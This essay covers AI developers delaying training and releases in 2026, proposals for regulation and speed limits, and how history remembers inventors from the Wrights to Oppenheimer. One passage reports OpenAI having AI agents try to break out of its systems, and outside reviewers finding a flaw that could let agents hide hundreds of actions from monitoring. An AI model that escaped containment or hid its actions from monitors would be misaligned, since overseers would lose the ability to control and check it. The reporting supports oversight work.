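Limits on access are simpler to enforce because the company runs the model on its own computers. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for hacking danger. According to OpenAI, the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the personal blog Tech Trenches.

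These limits give people time to repair the software that such a model could attack. They can't keep that ability scarce for long, because open-weight models have been catching up within months, and nobody can restrict access to a model people have already downloaded.

### Deciding when to train and release

AI companies have been delaying releases for years. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text from its opening lines. In one example it wrote a convincing news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model often repeated itself and once described a fire under water, but OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce false stories. The company withheld the largest version and released smaller ones first to give researchers time to study the risks, according to 字母榜.

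Six months later, two recent graduates of Brown University announced that they had reproduced the largest version with about $50,000 of free computing time. OpenAI released its own that November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have encouraged other developers to think about misuse, but it did not prevent others from reproducing the technology within a year.

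Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, but delayed Claude's release until March 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. By waiting, Anthropic avoided starting the rush to release chatbots but did not prevent it.

The delays of 2026 have mostly been shorter:

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Largest version of GPT-2 | Nearly nine months |
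| Anthropic, 2022 | First version of Claude | About a year |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Mythos | About four months |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most capable models | Less than two weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with a later version out within about two months |
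| Anthropic, November 2026 | Training of its next major model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI paused training in September after a failure of its own safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company tightened its security, cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out. It fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but the groups had not checked the repairs.

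Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in internal safety tests. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by Thanksgiving. OpenAI could evidently hold back a model it considered unsafe and still keep competing with other developers.

Anthropic described its decision to delay training its next AI model as a precaution. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company moved the start from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It wanted to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, and had already found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones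 next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

The company also began experimenting with a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to help develop more capable ones. Work on alignment and security is exempt. The wait could give researchers time to find faults in a model before it influences its successors, but its effect depends heavily on how the company classifies its projects, since many improvements make a model both safer and more useful.

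Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify any of this, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or could tell when training began. In its October share prospectus, the company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned investors that safety measures might reduce its sales. The blogger accepts that Anthropic probably moved the date, because lying in a prospectus would be legally risky, but notes that the company kept releasing profitable models on schedule.

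METR, an outside group, examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). At that speed, losing six weeks of work would set the company back as much as losing twelve weeks would have a year earlier. But a company that is still accelerating will soon make up the lost work. Anthropic redacted much of the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions make it harder for the public to check METR's work.

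### What they have asked of others

None of these delays was as long as Amodei thinks is needed. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. He had seen little point in the pause that many people called for in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weaker ones they had then. He changed his mind because AI was beginning to speed up its own development and because of the incidents of summer 2026.

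The essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as some banks have government supervisors working among their staff. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, though Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The essay also linked to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of leading AI companies.

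Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. Neither promised to slow down alone. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, which makes a joint slowdown legally awkward. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying companies should nevertheless work on voluntary standards while legislatures catch up.

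The US government preferred a voluntary approach, set out in the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company is to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have independent board members review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

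The accord now has deadlines. On 3 December, officials met the companies that signed it, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to have the internal team and auditor in place by the end of 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If the companies meet these dates, outsiders will have better evidence of what goes on inside them. But the accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development, and in Gan's model a company that slows down alone achieves only about 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would.

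In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei called for laws instead. They would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit self-improvement and the general pace of development. Regulators could block the training or use of a model inside a company as well as its sale. He also proposed that every leading company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build a better one, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own experiment.

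A company that asks for regulation may hope to burden smaller rivals. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and has opened an investigation into several AI companies, warned against letting them use safety concerns to build an anti-competitive "moat". Amodei's proposals would also restrict Anthropic, but a rich company can afford auditors more easily than a new one can. However, Amodei says states should remain free to pass stricter laws and companies should remain liable for harm even if they comply with the rules. A company that wanted only protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for either. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, supports both positions.

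#### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI has suggested how companies might measure a common limit. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that companies usually keep secret, on how well OpenAI's models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a fixed sample of its own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives the scores as log-perplexities, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems consistently at around 0.76.

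If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent, and 0.76 means about 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability would be roughly 50 per cent. He proposed that companies agree not to pass a limit, based on this and other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

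Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the same word a one-in-four chance. One treats the word as a single token and scores 1.39, where lower is better. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a one-in-two chance, and averages 0.69 per token. The second looks much better, although both predicted the word equally well. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would appear closer to any limit.

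Scoring each character instead of each token would solve that problem, but others would remain. Companies train on different data, and the measure misses gains from later training, which can be large. Someone would also have to check the scores and penalise any company that exceeded a limit. Pachocki did give competitors useful information by publishing OpenAI's figures, which is some evidence that he is serious.

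#### The European Union's powers

The European Union already has legal power over these companies. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their availability on the European market or have them withdrawn, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

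The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties in 2025, while Meta refused, objecting that the code went beyond the Act. The European Commission can penalize developers that fail to meet these duties, whereas the companies' promises to one another carry no penalty. But the Commission's power over a company depends on that company wanting to do business in Europe, and the Act does not limit how fast developers can train models.

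## How history remembers first developers

It is too early to know how people will remember the founders of today's AI companies, but we can look at how they remember earlier first developers. People often credit or blame first developers for the later effects of an invention as well as for the invention itself. They might, for example, hold James Watt partly responsible for the factories that used his improved steam engine, even though other people owned them. Reputation is a poor guide to influence, however, because first developers stay famous only if others have a reason to keep talking about them, and that reason may have little to do with what they changed.

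### Who flew first

Even the question of who invented something can take decades to settle. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, built a full-size aeroplane called the Aerodrome. It crashed into the Potomac River twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk.

In 1914 Langley's successor, Charles Walcott, hired the aircraft maker Glenn Curtiss to try the machine again. Curtiss stood to gain if Langley's aeroplane proved to have been capable of flight before the Wrights', because a US appeals court had ruled that January that he had infringed their patent. The Smithsonian's representative at the tests, Albert Zahm, was an expert witness for Curtiss in the patent case. The machine rose from a lake in New York State several times, but with Langley's engine it never stayed up for more than about five seconds. Smithsonian officials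 nevertheless announced that Langley had built the first aeroplane capable of sustained flight with a person on board, and later put the claim on a museum label.

Orville Wright, whose brother had died in 1912, objected that Curtiss had rebuilt the aeroplane. He compared the 1903 and 1914 versions on 35 points. The wings had a different curve and stronger supports, the pilot had better controls, and the propellers now resembled early Wright ones. With its new floats and a pilot, the machine weighed 1,170 pounds instead of 850. Tests of an aeroplane altered with eleven more years of knowledge could not show how the original would have performed.

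In 1928 Orville sent the brothers' 1903 Flyer to the Science Museum in London. The Smithsonian's new secretary, Charles Abbot, removed the claim from the label that year, but *The Relations Between the Smithsonian Institution and the Wright Brothers* (Abbot, 1928) still grouped Langley with the Wrights as "three great pioneers of human flight". According to *The Wright/Smithsonian*, Abbot refused in 1929 to publish a list of the changes to the Aerodrome because he did not want to embarrass the Smithsonian or the late Walcott. He refused again in 1934, when the aviator Charles Lindbergh tried to mediate.

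Abbot gave way in 1942, after the writer Fred Kelly told him about a forthcoming authorised biography of the Wrights. In *The 1914 Tests Of The Langley "Aerodrome"*, he printed Orville's whole list, regretted the choice of Curtiss, and accepted that the tests had not justified the Smithsonian's claims. In a letter quoted in *Resolution*, Orville replied that he understood the difficult position Abbot had inherited.

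The Flyer returned to Washington in late 1948, about ten months after Orville's death. His executors wanted to keep the quarrel from starting again, and according to a document on the German patent office (DPMA) website, they dictated the wording of the new label. Their contract with the Smithsonian also lets them take the aeroplane back if the institution ever claims that an earlier machine could carry a person in controlled, powered flight. The label is therefore weaker evidence that the Wrights were first than it looks, though their photographs, diaries and witnesses make a strong case without it.

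Many Brazilians still credit Alberto Santos-Dumont, who flew in Paris in 1906. They point out that his aeroplane took off on its own wheels in front of a crowd, while the Wrights had launched theirs from a rail with only a few people watching. The choice between these claims depends partly on what counts as flying, but it has little bearing on who influenced later aircraft. The Smithsonian's label for Langley's machine also had little bearing on this, because by 1914 pilots in many countries were already flying machines that owed little to Langley.

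### Watt as other people's hero

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, 24 years before James Watt was born, as Momentous Britain's *James Watt* points out. Watt's main contribution was the separate condenser, which more than doubled the engine's fuel efficiency. After he died in 1819, his son presented him as the greatest industrial innovator of his age and built a chapel to house a statue of him. The University of Birmingham's *James Watt and the celebration of innovation* describes the monument as part of a "filial project".

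The historian Christine MacLeod explains in *Heroes of Invention* (2007) why so many people joined in praising James Watt. Britons had often distrusted inventors, suspecting them of scheming to get other people's money. But in 1824 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, chaired a meeting to plan a national monument to Watt. Manufacturers wanted more political influence, and they used Watt's example to argue that industry had done as much as any general to defeat Napoleon. Some radicals complained that the praise left out the workmen whose skill had made his engines.

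The resulting statue in Westminster Abbey cost over £6,000, according to the Abbey's *James Watt*. In the statue's inscription, the politician Henry Brougham wrote that Watt had "enlarged the resources of his country" and "increased the power of man", crediting him with the effects of his condenser as well as the condenser itself. Manchester put up a copy in 1857. A historian quoted on The Victorian Web thinks the city used such statues to proclaim its industrial and political identity.

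*From engineer to scientist* (MacLeod and Tann, 2007) compares the 1919 centenary of James Watt's death with the 1931 centenary of Michael Faraday's discovery of electromagnetic induction. It finds that the organisers were again changing the image of the inventor, who now looked less like an engineer and more like a scientist.

Watt's effect on the economy during his working life was much smaller than the monuments to him suggest. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated in 1978 that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1 per cent lower with only the older kind of steam engine. Steam became far more important later in the nineteenth century, largely through high-pressure engines, which Watt had opposed as dangerous.

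### Haber, Nobel and Oppenheimer

In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a practical way to make ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air. Carl Bosch turned it into an industrial process. The scientist Vaclav Smil has estimated that food grown with fertiliser made this way fed about two-fifths of the world's people in 2000. Haber also directed the German army's chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915. When he won a Nobel Prize for the ammonia process in 1919, some scientists from Allied countries protested. People now usually discuss his ammonia work and the chlorine attack together.

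German factories also turned ammonia into explosives after the British blockade cut off nitrates from Chile. This probably prolonged the war more than gas did, but it is a much less familiar part of Haber's story.

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, but people now know him mainly for the prizes he founded in his will. The usual explanation is that when his brother Ludvig died in 1888, a French newspaper confused the two men and published an obituary of Alfred headed "The merchant of death is dead". Horrified, he decided to leave a better name behind.

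The evidence for this story is weak. Andrews, writing for the History channel's website, reports that historians have never found an original copy of the obituary and that some dismiss the story as a myth. *Character and Identity*, a book chapter, presents it as fact, but also credits Nobel with inventing nitroglycerin, which Ascanio Sobrero had made first. Smithsonian Magazine's *Blame Sloppy Journalism for the Nobel Prizes* quotes the obituary in different words and adds, "Or so the story goes". *Le Figaro* does seem to have printed a mistaken notice that April, but its insult, that people could hardly call the inventor of dynamite a benefactor of humanity, was much milder. Nobel also didn't sign his final will until 1895, and other things could have influenced him in those seven years.

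Alfred Nobel's biographer Kenne Fant thought Nobel had become obsessed with how he would be remembered. If Nobel created his prizes to improve his reputation, they worked well. They changed what people associate with his name, but not the effects of his explosives.

Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and many people call him the father of the bomb, although thousands of others worked on it. In October 1945 he told President Truman that he had blood on his hands. Truman later said he had replied that the blood was on his own hands and that Oppenheimer should let him worry about it. Truman was in effect defending the view that inventors are responsible only for the invention itself, but he did not persuade Oppenheimer or much of the public.

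The Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in June 1954, after a hearing, for reasons unrelated to Hiroshima. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Oppenheimer's security clearance*, the commission objected to supposed flaws in his character, namely his association with progressive causes and his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb. He died in 1967, and the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision in December 2022. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she blamed a "flawed process" that had violated the commission's own rules.

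When Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision against J. Robert Oppenheimer in December 2022, she did not rule on whether he should have kept his security clearance. The historian Wellerstein (2022), in *Oppenheimer*, therefore described him as "vacated but not vindicated". Some people still defend the original decision, as The American Spectator's *The Undeserved Rehabilitation of J. Robert Oppenheimer* shows. Christopher Nolan's film about him, released seven months after Granholm's order, probably did more for his public reputation than the order.

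Haber, Nobel and Oppenheimer all had a part in the uses for which people blame them. Haber supervised the gas attack himself, Nobel made and sold military explosives, and Oppenheimer helped advise the government that no demonstration of the bomb was likely to end the war. Their cases therefore don't prove that people hold inventors responsible for what others do with their inventions. Marie Curie had no part in the bomb, and few people blame her for it. Watt is a clearer exception to this pattern, because he received credit for other people's factories. Crediting Watt while not blaming Curie also runs against Knobe's finding that people are quicker to blame than to praise, though Curie, unlike Knobe's chairman, had no warning of the harm.

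### Szilard puts himself on trial

In *My Trial as a War Criminal*, Szilard (1949), who had organised the petition against using the bomb without warning, imagined the Soviet Union winning a third world war with a virus and putting American scientists and statesmen on trial. The prosecutor charges Szilard with urging the US government to develop atomic energy in October 1939, when the Soviets still considered the war imperialist, and with contributing to the bombing of Hiroshima.

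In Leo Szilard's short story "My Trial as a War Criminal", Szilard expects his objections to the bombing to clear him. He had given a memorandum to James Byrnes, later the secretary of state, six weeks before the first test. But Byrnes put it in his trouser pocket, and the defence can't find it in government files or at the local dry cleaners. The court rejects the published extracts from the memorandum because the passages cut for secrecy might contradict them. The prosecutor also objects to Szilard's petition, arguing that he should have known better than to send it through the army.

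The winners are no more innocent than the people they accuse, since their virus has killed a large number of children. When Truman's lawyer mentions such a virus, the judge replies that this is the trial of Truman "and not of Somebody Else". The court never sentences anyone. The virus gets loose in the Soviet city of Omsk, the vaccine fails, and the Soviet government has to ask the United States for help and agree to end the trials.

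Wellerstein (2014), in *Leo Szilard, war criminal?*, reads Szilard's story about physicists on trial mainly as a satire on victors' justice, under which even a dissident would not be safe. Soviet weapons designers took the story more personally. The physicist Andrei Sakharov showed it to his colleague Victor Adamsky, who recalled their amazement that neither the physicists in the story nor their lawyers could prove their innocence. The designers thought their own work on the bomb was necessary, but some could not "live in peace" because of its moral side.

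The text supports both readings. It is also harsher on makers than the British court in Hamburg, which acquitted a technician who had no power to stop the supply of poison gas. Szilard's prosecutor holds against him even his failed attempt to stop the bombing.

### How quickly attention fades

Most inventors are neither honored with a statue nor put on trial. In 2019 the social scientist Cristian Candia and four colleagues measured how quickly people stop paying attention to different kinds of work, using data on about 485,000 physics papers, nearly 1.7 million US patents, more than 18,000 songs, about 14,600 films and some 1,700 athletes. For papers and patents, they counted new citations over time. For the rest, they compared older and newer works and achievements by how often people played the songs, watched the film trailers or visited the athletes' Wikipedia pages.

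Well-known things attract attention partly because they are already well known. To separate this from the effect of age, the researchers compared items with similar success, such as papers that had collected the same number of citations so far. They found that attention drops quickly while it depends on people talking to one another, which they call communicative memory. It then fades slowly while it depends on books and other records, which they call cultural memory. In their model, the attention left after *t* years is *u* + *v*, where

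u = Ne^(−(p + r)t)

v = N × r/(p + r − q) × [e^(−qt) − e^(−(p + r)t)]

Here *N* is the initial attention. The part that comes from conversation is *u*, which people forget at rate *p* or put into records at rate *r*. The part that comes from records is *v*, which fades at rate *q*. If *N* = 100, *p* = 0.25, *r* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.02, attention falls to about 34 after five years and 19 after ten, but is still about 8 after forty.

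Records became more important than conversation after about five years for patents and nine for papers. For athletes this took 20 to 30 years.

*The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* (Candia and Uzzi, 2020) used the same model to test whether forgetting has sped up. Candia and Uzzi found that physicists and inventors forgot work faster as the number of papers and patents grew. Highly cited work lasted longer because more of it passed into cultural memory. The link with growing output is less certain for patents, because when they looked only at year-to-year changes, an increase in patents predicted faster forgetting only after a year's delay.

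Death brings a much shorter burst of attention. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) followed mentions of 2,362 public figures for 400 days after they died. In the fitted model for news coverage, the burst had fallen to about 7 per cent of its first-day size by the seventh day. After two weeks, it was smaller than the steady level of attention the average figure had built up while alive.

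These results only partly apply to inventors. A patent citation shows that someone referred to a document, not that the public remembers who wrote it, and the biographies in the 2019 study were all of athletes. People may also stop citing an invention because it has succeeded so completely that nobody thinks to mention it, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Once the model allows for existing fame, attention can only fall, so the model can't explain revivals that depended on other people's efforts, such as Watt becoming a national hero after his death or a film renewing interest in Oppenheimer.

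### The people missing from the list

Any argument based on famous first developers leaves out the forgotten ones. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 first developers greatly influenced the future, and that people remember half of those 100 but only 1 per cent of the other 900. Of the 59 developers remembered, 50, or 85 per cent, would be influential. Someone who studied only those 59 would conclude that first developers usually shape the future, when only a tenth of all first developers did. They would also miss the other 50 influential developers.

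Matthew Murray, an engineer who founded the locomotive industry in Leeds, might be one of the first developers whom history has overlooked. According to Matt Edgar's blog, when the city chose a famous engineer for one of its statues, it picked Murray's rival Watt. A local newspaper reader complained that Murray lay in a "neglected and half-forgotten grave".

Harmful influence can go unnoticed too. The American chemist Thomas Midgley helped introduce leaded petrol, which poisoned people around the world, and the refrigerant gases that later damaged the ozone layer. He received some of his profession's highest honours before he died in 1944, and he is far less well known than Oppenheimer.

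A better sample would start with a list made before anyone knew who would become famous. Candia and his colleagues came close by using patents whether or not anyone remembered their inventors, though citation counts don't measure how much an invention changed people's lives.
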